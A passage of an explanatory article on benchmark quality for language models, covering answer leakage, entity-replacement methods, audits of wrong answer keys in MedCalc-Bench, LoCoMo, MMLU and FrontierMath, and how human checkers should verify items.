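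This check compares a question only with those it depends on, so it can miss a leak between two unrelated questions about the same video. A builder can look for such leaks by giving a model all the other items from the same context, without the context itself, and then asking the question. If the model correctly answers a question it failed in an ordinary closed-book trial, one of the other items probably supplied the answer.

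Metadata, such as a file name, date or document title, can also give away the target. If the benchmark stores Maya's chat as "coeliac-diagnosis.txt" and the tested model can see the file name, the target leaks however the query is worded. A builder who pastes only the query into a chat window will miss this, so the closed-book trial should withhold the context but keep everything else the tested model will receive, including file names and tool descriptions. The Information Necessity rule in *Mem2ActBench* covers tool descriptions for the same reason.

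### Known facts and answers that fit everybody

A well-written item still leaks if the tested model already knows the target fact. One cause is contamination, where the item was in the model's training data. Balepur and colleagues look for contamination by searching the web for the question and its answer, then asking GPT-5 whether the results contain the item. They found 47% of TruthfulQA online. The method's flags were correct 86% of the time, but it missed many items that people could find with ordinary search engines.

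Such a search deliberately excludes pages that contain the fact but not the question. A model can learn from those pages too, so it may still be able to answer an item from memory even if the item appears nowhere online. The only way to find out is to test the model. Wu and colleagues put their website questions to two models without web access. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 8.1% of them, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, answered 9.9%.

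Some passes in a closed-book trial come from generic answers, such as advice to read the ingredients and ask about allergens. These answers require no special knowledge and pass because the key or the judge accepts too much. To detect them, a builder can grade the same reply against the keys of similar items about other users. If the same advice passes for Maya, for a user with a nut allergy and for a user with no illness, the keys need to be more specific.

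Lenient instructions to the judge make generic answers more likely to pass. Under Wu and colleagues' grading prompt, a reply can contain more information than the key and still pass, as long as nothing in it conflicts with the key. A model that has no information about Maya might pass under such a rule by listing a suitable lunch for every common diet.

### Leakage error and answerability gain

An item that no model can answer without the context may also be impossible to answer with it. The closed-book trial therefore needs a partner, the *gold-context trial*, in which the model receives exactly the passage that holds the target fact. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, combine the two trials in two measures:

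leakage error = closed-book accuracy

answerability gain = gold-context accuracy − closed-book accuracy

They call the second measure "answerability accuracy", but it is a difference between two accuracies. A good benchmark has a low leakage error and a high answerability gain.

Suppose a builder has 100 items like Maya's. A model passes 30 without any chat and 85 with the relevant exchange, so the leakage error is 30% and the answerability gain is 55 percentage points. The results for individual items contain more information:

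| | Passes with the passage | Fails with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes without it** | 25 | 5 |
| **Fails without it** | 60 | 10 |

The 60 items that the model passes only with the passage work as intended. The 25 that it passes either way leak their answers, unless the model guessed correctly by luck. The ten that it always fails may be difficult, badly worded or marked with the wrong answer in the key. The five that it passes only without the passage are worth checking, because the passage may contradict the key. The gain of 55 is the 60 items where the passage helped minus the five where it hurt, so the leaks and possible contradictions can't be identified from the average alone.

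The gain can also hide how many items nobody can answer. A benchmark with 50% closed-book and 90% gold-context accuracy has a gain of 40 points, and so does one with 2% and 42%. On the second benchmark, the model fails more than half of the items even with the right passage in its context.

### Replacing the names in old benchmarks

Something close to that happened in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, who were studying retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to a language model. Three benchmarks for such systems, HotpotQA, WikiHop and QASC, contain many questions that current models can answer from memory, so scores depend little on search quality.

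The researchers compared two remedies, both using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. In direct generation, the model was given an old item and wrote a new one with a new passage. The prompt required different names and facts, and a question that nobody could answer without the passage. In entity replacement, which they call SeedRG, the model kept the old item but replaced names throughout the query, answer and passage with invented ones of the same type, such as a band name with an invented band name. Further checks discarded items whose chain of reasoning had changed or which a model could answer without the passage.

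Three stronger models then took both trials. The table shows closed-book accuracy, followed by gold-context accuracy, which is the sum of the paper's two measures:

| Benchmark and tested model | Original | Direct generation | Entity replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-5 | 50% → 84% | 19% → 69% | 1% → 43% |
| HotpotQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% → 93% | 31% → 78% | 14% → 73% |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% → 81% | 18% → 64% | 4% → 51% |
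| WikiHop, GPT-5 | 63% → 83% | 39% → 72% | 11% → 57% |
| WikiHop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% → 93% | 42% → 88% | 13% → 79% |
| WikiHop, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% → 81% | 35% → 73% | 6% → 57% |
| QASC, GPT-5 | 75% → 93% | 32% → 73% | 14% → 85% |
| QASC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% → 99% | 53% → 82% | 17% → 86% |
| QASC, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% → 98% | 38% → 76% | 16% → 92% |

Asking the generator not to leak helped only partly. The models could still answer between 18% and 53% of the directly generated questions without the passage, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better on the new WikiHop questions than on the old ones. One of the new questions asked for the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*, which any of these models can answer without the passage.

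Entity replacement reduced leakage in every row of the paper's table. The abstract gives the reduction as 78% or more, but the table shows 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on WikiHop. The QASC figures may be close to the minimum possible, because each question has eight answer options and blind guessing would score 12.5%.

The drawback is clearest for GPT-5 on HotpotQA. Its closed-book accuracy fell from 50% to 1% (one question out of 74), but its accuracy with the gold passage also fell, from 84% to 43%. Because the answerability gain rose from 34 to 42 points, a builder who looked only at the paper's two measures would see an improvement on both.

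The method should produce some of that fall, because GPT-5 could already answer half of the original benchmark's questions from memory, which raised its gold-context score too. A fairer comparison uses only the questions it could not answer from memory. It answered at least 25 of 37 such questions (68%) when given the original passages, and about 31 of 73 (42%) when given the passages with invented names. The new items were therefore considerably harder, even after allowing for memory.

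Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 73% of the same questions with the same passages, so at least 22 of the questions that GPT-5 missed were answerable. But all three models scored 20 to 41 points lower than on the originals. This may be because GPT-4o-mini replaced a name in one sentence and missed it in another, or because the models rely on background knowledge even when they have a passage to read. A benchmark builder would have to read the failed items to find out.

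The gold passages don't set a strict upper limit on performance either. With HippoRAG, a search system that Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-5 correctly answered 47% of the altered HotpotQA questions, three more questions than with the gold passages. With only 74 questions in total, that difference could easily be chance.

### Does a confident wrong answer prove the context false?

Liu and colleagues also use closed-book answers, which the model gives without seeing the passage, to judge whether a generated passage is true. If the model answers correctly, they count the item as leaking. If it answers confidently but incorrectly, and its answer contradicts the passage, they call the passage factually inconsistent. They count any other item as non-leaking. By this rule, 53% to 70% of the directly generated items were factually inconsistent, compared with none of the items with replaced names.

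Their example is a question about the lead guitarist of a band called The Echoes. The generated passage gives the name Alex Chen, but without the passage, the model answered Vic Briggs, who played in a real band of that name. GPT-4o-mini probably invented Alex Chen, but the model's answer is weak evidence of that, because many bands could be called The Echoes and models often confidently give wrong answers.

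Applying the rule to the original HotpotQA benchmark as a control would show how often it classifies true passages as inconsistent. GPT-5 failed half of the original questions without the passages, and some of those failures were probably confident wrong answers. The rule would classify the corresponding passages as inconsistent, although people wrote them for Wikipedia. Only a rate well above the control rate would be evidence of invented facts.

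The result for entity replacement is zero because the model's response to a question about Aetherius, an invented band, was that the answer was unclear. This left the passage nothing to contradict. That passage is no truer than the one about The Echoes, but the measure only detects conflict between a passage and the model's own answer, regardless of which is right.

Such a conflict doesn't necessarily make an item unusable. At least 53% of the directly generated items were labeled inconsistent, but GPT-5 answered 69% to 73% of all the directly generated items correctly with the passage, so in many cases its answers must have followed the passage rather than its prior belief. A builder has to compare the answer key with a reliable source to find out whether it is false.

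### The limits of filtering

Most benchmark builders who run closed-book trials drop the items that a model passes. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GISA*, did this for a web search benchmark with human-written queries. They gave each query to DeepSeek-V3.2 with its reasoning mode and web search turned off, excluded any query that it answered perfectly, and kept 373.

This filter is lenient because it removes only the queries that a model answers perfectly. For 253 of the queries, the answer is a table, with 46 entries on average. If a model produces 45 of 46 entries from memory, the query stays in the benchmark. Only 22 queries have a single item as their answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 might also have answered more of the queries with reasoning turned on.

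When answers are short, a filter can instead throw out sound items because of a lucky guess. Liu and colleagues asked each question three times without the passage and rejected the item if any reply was correct. A model that guesses at random each time has a 33% chance of being right at least once with eight options, and a 58% chance with four. A benchmark builder can avoid this by rejecting an item only after several correct answers out of many attempts, or by asking the question without options.

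A filter's results also depend on the model used to run it. GPT-4o-mini produced the items with replaced names, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still answer 13% to 17% of them without the passages. Later models will also know things that no model could have known when the builders ran the filter. One of Wu and colleagues' questions was where and when the Materials Research Society would hold its autumn meeting in 2025. The model o1, whose knowledge ended in October 2023, replied that the society had not yet announced the place and dates. The answer was Boston, from 30 November to 5 December, and a model trained in 2026 may well have learned it. Closed-book tests therefore need to be repeated for each new model, even if the benchmark has not changed.

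Rewriting a leaking question, as Sharif and colleagues did, keeps the item but can make the question too vague. If a builder changes "Which gluten-free lunch should I pack?" to "What should I do about tomorrow?", the question no longer leaks, but a good reply no longer has to mention food. Each rewritten item needs both trials again to check that the leak is gone and that the model can still answer with the passage.

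Filtering also raises the share of items with wrong keys. A model answering from memory almost never matches a wrong key, so the filter keeps nearly all the items with wrong keys while it removes sound ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have a wrong key and the filtering model can answer 40% of the other 950 from memory. The filter removes 380 sound items and leaves 620, including all 50 with wrong keys, so their share rises from 5% to 8%. The gold-context trial will flag most of these 50, but it will also flag items that are merely difficult, so someone then has to check the answers.

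## How often are the model's reference answers wrong?

Audits of published benchmarks have found faults in about 2% to 42% of the items, with the 42% coming from a benchmark that mathematicians wrote. The best evidence on answer keys that a language model helped to make is an audit of the medical benchmark MedCalc-Bench, which estimated an error rate of at least 27%.

### How a key goes wrong

One MedCalc-Bench item, which Ye and colleagues reproduce, asks for a patient's albumin-corrected anion gap. Doctors use this figure to work out why a patient's blood is too acidic, and albumin is a protein in the blood. The usual formula is:

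corrected gap = sodium − chloride − bicarbonate + 2.5 × (4 − albumin)

The patient's note gives sodium as 136, chloride as 101 and bicarbonate as 5, so the anion gap before correction is 30, which is high. The note does not give albumin, and GPT-4 apparently used the haemoglobin value, 17.1, in its place, although no patient could have that much albumin. This made the reference answer 30 − 32.75 = −2.75. The arithmetic is correct, but a tested model can match this answer only by repeating the mistake. The correct response is that the note lacks the albumin value the formula needs.

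A generator that has to produce an answer will often produce one even when the question has no valid answer. In another MedCalc-Bench item, the answer key applies a correction meant for patients with high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low. All the inputs are available, but the calculation makes no sense for this patient.

A generator can also write a wrong key by relying on general knowledge instead of the context. Suppose Maya mentions in the chat that her doctor has told her to avoid oats as well. The generator might still write "a gluten-free oat bar" as the key because most people with coeliac disease can eat uncontaminated oats, but that answer is wrong for Maya.

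Faulty calculations can also come from code written by people. The benchmark's builders wrote the scripts that turned GPT-4's extracted values into scores, and one script counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale (a measure of consciousness) twice. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, compared all 55 scripts with their medical sources and listed more than 20 errors. The script for an index of chronic illness contained the typo "liver_diease", so every patient with liver disease got no points for it. Another script gave the molecular weight of bilirubin as 548.66 instead of 584.66.

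Some of the changes on Krohn-Grimberghe's list replace an old rule with a newer one, and an answer key can go out of date without anyone making a mistake. Doctors compare opioid doses by converting them to an equivalent dose of morphine. Older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention multiplied daily methadone doses above 60 mg by 12, and the current guidance multiplies them by 4.7. A daily methadone dose of 100 mg therefore converts to 1,200 mg of morphine under the old rule and 470 mg under the new one. Some US states still publish the old rule, as Ye and colleagues point out, so both answers have official support for now.

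Other items have several correct answers because the query leaves something open. Many of the patient notes follow somebody over weeks or months, but the query rarely specifies whether to compute the score on arrival, at the worst point or at discharge. The same problem arises in *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), which tests whether models can produce the word that fits a definition and has a list of acceptable answers for each item. When a second model, Llama-3.1-70B, rebuilt the lists for 299 English items, 61% were identical to the originals and another 28% contained all the old answers and some more. Grading with the new lists changed 5% to 7% of the failing marks in English and 17% to 26% in Chinese. The new lists may accept too many answers, since a model made them too, but a tested model's score depends on which list the grader uses.

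### What people checked in MedCalc-Bench

For *MedCalc-Bench*, Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024) chose 55 calculators from MDCalc, a website popular with doctors, and collected more than 180,000 public patient notes. GPT-3.5 identified notes that suited each calculator, GPT-4 extracted the values, and medical professionals "verified and corrected" them. Scripts then computed the scores from the corrected values. The paper describes the final answers as manually reviewed, but its account of the data collection does not give the number of reviewers or how many values they changed.

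After this check, 21 calculators had no usable note. The builders generated notes from templates for ten of them, and clinicians wrote notes for the other eleven. Each of the 21 calculators got 20 notes, so about 420 of the 1,047 test items probably did not depend on GPT-4's reading of a note.

Khandekar and colleagues also noticed the timing problem. They told the model to use values from the patient's first day in hospital, but conceded that those values are sometimes hard to identify.

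### How the audit worked

Ye and colleagues first had a language model look for reference answers that might be wrong, so that physicians wouldn't have to recompute a thousand scores. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models available in mid-2025.

In the first phase, Gemini received each test item with its reference answer, the values GPT-4 had extracted and a description of the calculation. It looked up the scoring rule on the web and judged whether the reference answer was right. Ye and colleagues ran this five times per item and called an answer a likely error if at least four runs rejected it. They found 279 likely errors among the 1,047 items (26.6%). A physician picked seven of these from his own specialty and agreed with Gemini's objection to each.

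The suspect reference answers involved 40 of the 55 calculators. Only 34 calculators used notes from which GPT-4 had extracted values, so at least six of the 40 used notes made from templates or written by clinicians. Unless Gemini wrongly flagged every suspect answer for those calculators, GPT-4's misreading of notes can't explain all the errors.

A checker who sees a key tends to be drawn towards it. In the second phase, Gemini therefore got only the note and the query, plus web search and a tool for running Python code, and computed the score afresh. It could also answer that the score was not computable. Ye and colleagues accepted a new key if four of five runs agreed, or if three agreed and a fourth came very close. This gave them new keys for 887 items:

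| Result of the recomputation | Items |
|---|---|
| Within 5% of the original key | 601 |
| More than 5% away from the original key | 220 |
| Not computable from the note | 66 |
| No agreement between the runs | 160 |
| **Total** | **1,047** |

The 220 and the 66 total 286 items, or 27.3% of the test set. Ye and colleagues write "at least" because they count all 160 unresolved items as correct, and those were probably the hardest. Among the 887 resolved items, the share is 32%.

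But 27.3% is a minimum only if Gemini was right whenever it disagreed with the original key. Five runs of one model can all make the same mistake, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) measured how often this happens on medical exam questions. On three benchmarks, all eight of a system's first answers were identical for 55% to 59% of the questions, and 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers did not match the key. Some of those keys may be wrong, and Gemini had tools to look up rules and do the arithmetic. Still, requiring runs to agree mainly removes random slips and leaves any misunderstanding that all the runs share.

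The similarity of the two totals, 26.6% and 27.3%, is also weaker support than it looks, because the same model produced both and two totals can be close even if some of the items counted in them differ.

### What the physicians found

For the third phase, Ye and colleagues ranked the items by how far apart the original and recomputed keys were and drew 50 from the ranking. Three physicians divided these among themselves and worked out the answers from the note and the query, usually without seeing either key. Their answers matched the original key on 10 of the 50 items (20%) and the recomputed key on 37 (74%).

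The 20% figure applies only to the 50 sampled items, not to MedCalc-Bench as a whole. All 50 came from the 286 suspects, and the ranking favoured the largest disagreements, so the sample contains the items where an error was most likely. If physicians would have accepted 20% of the keys for all 286 suspects and every key for the other 761 items, 78% of the original keys would be right. This is only a rough illustration, because the remaining suspects may include a higher share of correct keys than the sample did, while the 160 unresolved items almost certainly include some wrong keys.

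In the same sample, 13 of the 50 recomputed keys also differed from the physician's answers. A builder who automatically replaced every suspect key with Gemini's answer would remove many errors but also leave or introduce some.

The comparison was lenient for whole-number scores below 20. Ye and colleagues counted a one-point difference as agreement, although a tested model that misses such a score by one point fails the item. The comparison was also not conclusive, because only one physician worked on each item, and physicians can also miscalculate or reasonably disagree about an ambiguous note.

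### What the wrong keys did to scores and training

In February 2026, Ye and colleagues gave the 887 resolved items to four leading models with web search and code execution. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% when graded against the original answer keys, and the same replies scored 16 to 23 points higher against the new keys.

Part of that rise may come from how the new keys were made. Gemini wrote nearly all of them, and they cover only items on which its runs agreed. Those items are probably easier than average. Other models may also share some of Gemini's tendencies, such as using the same version of a scoring rule. But the physicians' answers clearly matched the new keys better where the two sets differed most, so most of the rise is probably real.

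The error affected published results. Anthropic reported a MedCalc-Bench score of 61.3% for Claude Opus 4.5, according to Krohn-Grimberghe's results table. Ye and colleagues tried to reproduce the figures from Anthropic's January 2026 healthcare launch and came closest with the original version of the benchmark, so those figures probably understate the models' abilities.

Benchmark answer keys are also used as training data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training reinforces whatever led to rewarded answers. If the reward depends on matching a key, the model is rewarded for a wrong answer when the key is wrong. To measure the effect, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small model, on the same 4,593 items from the benchmark's training set, changing only the answer keys. One copy was rewarded for matching the original keys and the other for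 matching keys that Gemini had recomputed.

| Test | Trained on original keys | Trained on recomputed keys |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items, graded by the physicians' answers | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 items, graded by the recomputed keys | 62.6% | 71.4% |
| MedCalc-Bench version 1.2 | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| MedCalc-Bench-Verified | 61.6% | 63.0% |
| MedQA, a set of medical exam questions | 78.2% | 78.4% |

The most striking gap, 13.5 points in the first row, comes from only the 50 items on which the two sets of keys disagreed strongly. The second row uses keys made by the same procedure as the better copy's training keys, which gives that copy an advantage. The last three rows avoid both problems and show gains of 0.2 to 1.4 points. Across these three tests and two ways of sampling the replies, Ye and colleagues estimated an average gain of 0.9 points.

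Qwen3-8B scored 28% on the physicians' items before training. The copy trained on the original keys improved by about ten points, so it learned something useful despite the errors. What it learned from the wrong keys was mostly the particular mistakes of this benchmark.

### What later versions fixed

MedCalc-Bench versions 1.1 and 1.2 came out in November 2025, and a further version, MedCalc-Bench-Verified, followed in December. The release notes mention repairs to the calculators and replacements for patient notes that did not suit their queries. Ye and colleagues estimate that version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the original test items and annotations. They welcome the revisions but complain that the release notes are too brief to show how the new material was chosen and checked.

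Krohn-Grimberghe's results suggest that the verified version still has faults. GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, answered its 1,100 test items with the relevant formula in the prompt and failed 198. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Thinking, a stronger model, then solved 140 of these. Krohn-Grimberghe examined the last 58 by hand, with help from GPT-5.2's assessment of its own replies:

- 29 were probably the model's own errors.
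- 19 came from a faulty key or faulty grading.
- 10 were too ambiguous to settle.

Ten of the 19 come from one bug. The script for APACHE II, a score for patients in intensive care, looks for chronic illness under one name while the data store it under another, so it never adds the points for chronic illness.

The 1.7% fault rate (19 of 1,100 items) is not comparable with the 27% for the original version, because Krohn-Grimberghe looked for wrong keys only among items that two models had failed. If a model reproduced the benchmark's error, the item passed and nobody checked it.

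Researchers have begun using the corrected data. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) uses a corrected release and keeps to one fixed version throughout, citing the audits as the reason for both.

### Wrong keys in LoCoMo

LoCoMo is a widely used test of memory for long conversations. To build it, Maharana, Lee and colleagues (*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, 2024) had GPT-3.5 play two characters who chat and exchange pictures over several months. Human annotators then edited nearly 15% of the messages and removed or replaced about 19% of the pictures.

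It is less clear who wrote LoCoMo's questions. Maharana and colleagues call them "QA annotations" and took the answers from the wording of the conversations where they could. This suggests human annotators, but they don't identify the writers in their description of the task. The errors in LoCoMo's answer keys therefore can't be counted as a language model's errors.

penfieldlabs (2026), in *We audited LoCoMo*, judged 99 of 1,540 keys wrong, or 6.4%. In one item, the key names the car in a picture as a Ferrari 488 GTB. The conversation contains only the words "this beauty", and the picture's caption is "a red sports car". The model name appears in a hidden field with the search terms for the stock photo. Whoever wrote the key evidently relied on information that the tested system never receives. Another key resolves "last Saturday" to a Sunday. In 24 items, the question or key attributes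 a remark to the wrong speaker, so a system that keeps track of the speakers will contradict the key.

From these figures, penfieldlabs estimates that a perfect system could score at most about 93.6%. That limit holds only if the grader sticks strictly to the reference answers. GPT-4o-mini usually grades LoCoMo answers, and when penfieldlabs gave it deliberately wrong answers on the right topic, it accepted 63% of them. A vague answer can therefore pass even when the reference answer is wrong, so these errors may lower a system's score less if it answers vaguely than if it answers exactly.

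The post does not disclose whether penfieldlabs has a commercial interest in memory software. A company selling such software would benefit if customers stopped trusting the scores its competitors advertise. But penfieldlabs published all 99 disputed items with its methods and scripts, so anybody can check them against the conversations.

Such errors also spread to later benchmarks. LoCoMo-Plus added a new type of question but reused all 1,540 old ones unchanged, including the 99 with disputed answer keys.

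### Errors in benchmarks written by people

Answer keys written by people can also be wrong. MMLU consists of questions from human exams. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) summarises a preprint about it that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder posted on 1 December 2026. They gave 5,406 of the questions to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found 69 where all twelve chose the same answer and the key was different. Yue and Vance could determine whether the key was right for 63 of these, and it was wrong in all 63.

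One question is about what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when somebody buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

The error rate of 63 out of 63 applies only to questions on which twelve strong models unanimously reject the key. MMLU-Redux, an earlier expert review, had already corrected the keys to 85 of the 5,406 questions, and 34 of those were also among the 69. Yue and Vance found 29 new errors, bringing the total to at least 114 wrong keys, or 2.1% of the questions. Their method would have missed 51 of the 85 errors the experts found.

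Other audits show the same effect of selection. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes a check of medical exam questions by Claude Opus 5.5. The model answered each question before it judged the key, and it did not know how other models had answered. A second reviewer then had to defend the key, and an objection stood only if this reviewer also gave up on it:

| Group of questions | Questions | Objections that stood | Share |
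|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve tested models missed | 107 | 65 | 61% |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 13% |
| All twelve solved (random sample) | 60 | 0 | 0% |

Questions that every model fails are therefore useful for finding wrong keys, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many there are. Some keys in the last row may also be wrong, despite the zero. If a wrong key matches a mistake that language models commonly make, all twelve models will give that answer and be marked correct, and the auditor, which is also a language model, will probably approve the key.

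Models can also agree on a wrong answer. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) tested three models on questions about images and found that when two of them were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% expected by chance. Yue and Vance used more models, and probably stronger ones, which may explain why the models' joint objections were so often correct.

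For some questions, people never agreed on the answer. VQA v2 is a collection of questions about photographs, each answered by ten people. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) calls an official answer disputed if three or fewer of the ten gave it. 13% of all official answers are disputed, compared with 53% among questions that every tested model failed. For one of the questions, the official answer is "photoshop", which only one annotator gave, while the models answered "camouflage", "genetics" and "zebra".

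The highest error rate is in FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research group Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the new version of 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%). Not every error means that the answer was wrong, because the wording can also be at fault. A typical problem takes a specialist hours and the hardest take days, so a reviewer who reads the solution through once has little chance of noticing a slip.

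### Why these rates do not show who errs more

The audits do not show whether people or models write better answer keys. Comparing the 27% for MedCalc-Bench with the 2% for MMLU would favor people, but comparing it with the 42% for FrontierMath would favor models.

| Benchmark | Who made the keys | What the auditors counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCalc-Bench, original version | GPT-4, medical reviewers and scripts that people wrote | Keys that a model's recomputation contradicted or found impossible | 27.3% |
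| LoCoMo | Probably human annotators | Keys that the auditor judged wrong | 6.4% |
| MMLU, 5,406 questions | People | Errors known from expert review or unanimous models | At least 2.1% |
| VQA v2 | People | Official answers that at most three of ten people gave | 13% |
| FrontierMath | Mathematicians | Problems that Epoch AI corrected or removed | 42% |

The subject alone can greatly affect how often reference answers are wrong. *PolyRoute* (2026) describes a benchmark whose reference answers, written by models of one family, assign each customer message to billing, technical support or neither. A model from another family labelled all 322 test items without seeing these answers and disagreed on nine, or 2.8%. Sorting a message takes a single judgement, whereas some of the scores in MedCalc-Bench depend on as many as 31 details from a patient's note, and one wrong detail can make the reference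 answer wrong. If each of 20 details were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 18% of the scores would be based on at least one wrong detail.

The audit method matters about as much. Ye and colleagues mention that Wang and colleagues had clinicians review the same MedCalc-Bench test set and recommended removing 10.3% of the items. Ye and colleagues' own audit of those answer keys found a rate more than two and a half times as high. An audit will find more errors if it defines them more strictly, uses a more capable model or takes more time. The reported error rate for FrontierMath, for example, rose from a third to 42% within a month.

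Errors also can't always be traced to one kind of author. A wrong score in MedCalc-Bench may come from GPT-4's misreading, a reviewer's failure to catch it, or a programmer's typing error. Most of the audits of human-written answer keys used language models to find errors, so they miss any errors those models also make.

A fair comparison would hold all of this constant. Researchers would give people and a language model the same contexts and target facts, mix the resulting questions, and have experts answer all of them, or a random sample, without seeing the reference answers or knowing who wrote them. They would also need to report how much time and money each kind of author had, because a clinician with an hour for each note will make fewer mistakes than one with two minutes.

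## What should human checkers do, and what do they miss?

Leakage and accuracy need separate checks because different information must be hidden from the checker in each. A checker who knows the target fact can't easily tell whether the question gives it away. To judge whether the answer key is accurate, a checker needs the whole context but should not see the key at first. A checker who sees the context, question and key all at once is unlikely to do either check well.

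Knowing the target can make a checker too lenient or too strict. If the generator writes "Which bakery near the station is safe for me?", a checker who has just read about Maya's coeliac disease may approve the query because it names no illness and no ingredient. A stranger will notice the word "safe" and guess that the person asking has a problem with some food. A checker who has bread in mind may also reject the harmless question about food for the train because it suggests sandwiches.

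A checker who sees the answer key may simply agree with it. This influence of a suggested answer on a person's own judgement is called anchoring. For example, a checker who sees "a rye sandwich" next to Maya's diagnosis, and vaguely remembers that people with coeliac disease avoid wheat, may reason that rye isn't wheat and approve the key. If the same checker first had to write down a lunch for Maya, they would probably look up what she can eat and then notice that the key conflicts with her diagnosis.

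### Guess, answer, compare

Li and colleagues checked the keys of OKBench, their benchmark of daily news questions, in an order that deals with both problems. Four PhD students in computer science each received 25 multiple-choice questions about five news articles. For each article, they took three steps:

1. They guessed the answers without the article or any other source.
2. They read the article and answered the same questions from it.
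3. They saw the key and judged whether the article supported it exactly.

Step 1 is a closed-book trial, in which people answer without the article, and step 2 is a *blind check*, in which the checker answers before seeing the key. The closed-book trial has to come first because people who have read the article can no longer answer without knowledge of it.

The students guessed 10 of the 100 answers correctly. Li and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge is not enough to answer the questions, but random guessing among four options would have scored about 25. The form had an "I do not know" option, which the students probably chose when they were unsure. GPT-4o scored 60% without the articles, and still got 18% when it had to produce the answers without any options. People know fewer facts than such a model, so a correct guess by a person suggests a leak, but a wrong one is only weak evidence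 that a model would also fail. People are more useful for explaining a leak, because they can point to the word that gave the answer away.

For an open-ended item like Maya's, one stranger's answer is weak evidence. If one in five ordinary lunches is gluten-free, a stranger has a 20% chance of proposing suitable food by luck. With three strangers, all three will do so on just under 1% of sound items, and at least two will on about 10%. A builder could reject an item if all three pass and review it if only two do.

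In step 2, the students, who had not seen the key, chose the same option as the key all 100 times. This is good evidence that the keys matched the articles. But the articles themselves can be wrong, and Li and colleagues warn that their system may pass on false reports. The students also had to pick from the generator's options, so they could not give a better answer that the generator had left out.

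In step 3, the students judged that the articles exactly supported only 88 of the 100 keys. All 12 objections came from one student, who had chosen those answers in step 2. The student later said they had been unsure about a date and had overthought the question. Li and colleagues blame the design of the form and treat all the keys as correct.

The 92% for clarity comes from a different panel and different questions. Four other students rated 60 questions each, covering 200 questions, 40 of them rated twice. They judged whether each question was clear and whether it was "fresh", meaning that a reader would need that day's news to answer it. Freshness is therefore a judgement about leakage. The students marked a question ambiguous in 19 of the 240 ratings and stale in 58. They passed a question on both counts in only 66% of the ratings.

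Li and colleagues use clarity as their main measure because freshness is hard to judge. One student cited a Senate bill whose text had been public since May, although newspapers took no interest until the vote. Individual students called between 4 and 26 of 60 questions stale. Having checkers try to answer a question tests leakage better than asking their opinion of it, since the result doesn't depend on each person's idea of what counts as common knowledge.

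The two panels also seem to have worked on questions from different days. The questions on the clarity form are dated 16 July 2025, while a sample question from the correctness form is about 21 March. The results therefore don't show that any one set of OKBench questions was both 92% clear and 100% correct.

### What 100 clean items prove

A sample without errors does not show that the whole set has none. If a share *p* of the keys is wrong and a checker reads *n* items at random, the chance of finding no wrong key is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest error rate that remains plausible is usually taken to be the one that would produce such a clean sample only 5% of the time:

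*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

For 100 items, this gives 3.0%. OKBench's 22 March 2025 set has 2,350 questions, so it could contain about 70 wrong answer keys even though the students found none.

| Result of the check | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong keys in 2,350 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 wrong in 25 | 11.3% | 265 |
| 0 wrong in 100 | 3.0% | 69 |
| 1 wrong in 100 | 4.7% | 110 |
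| 0 wrong in 300 | 1.0% | 23 |

The row for 25 items matters because Li and colleagues add up the results "out of 100" but do not say whether the four students had different questions. If all four had the same 25, the check would be consistent with about 265 wrong keys. Even 100 different questions would come from only 20 articles. If the generator misreads an article, it may get several keys wrong, so a builder learns less from five questions about one article than from five questions about five articles.

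A random sample is the right way to estimate the error rate, but checkers can find errors faster by reading the items where a model's answer differs from the key. With the articles in its context, OpenAI's o3-mini matched 97.3% of the keys in the March set. It differed on about 64 items, which a person could read in an afternoon. Some of those differences will be the model's own mistakes, and this method will miss any wrong key that o3-mini's answer matches.

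The formula also assumes that checkers notice every wrong key in the sample. If they notice only half, finding none in a sample of 100 is compatible with an error rate of 5.9%, or about 140 wrong keys. A builder can measure how many errors checkers notice by planting some, such as the rye sandwich, among the ordinary items. If checkers find 12 of 20 planted errors, they probably miss a large share of the real ones too.

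### Does seeing the key sway the checker?

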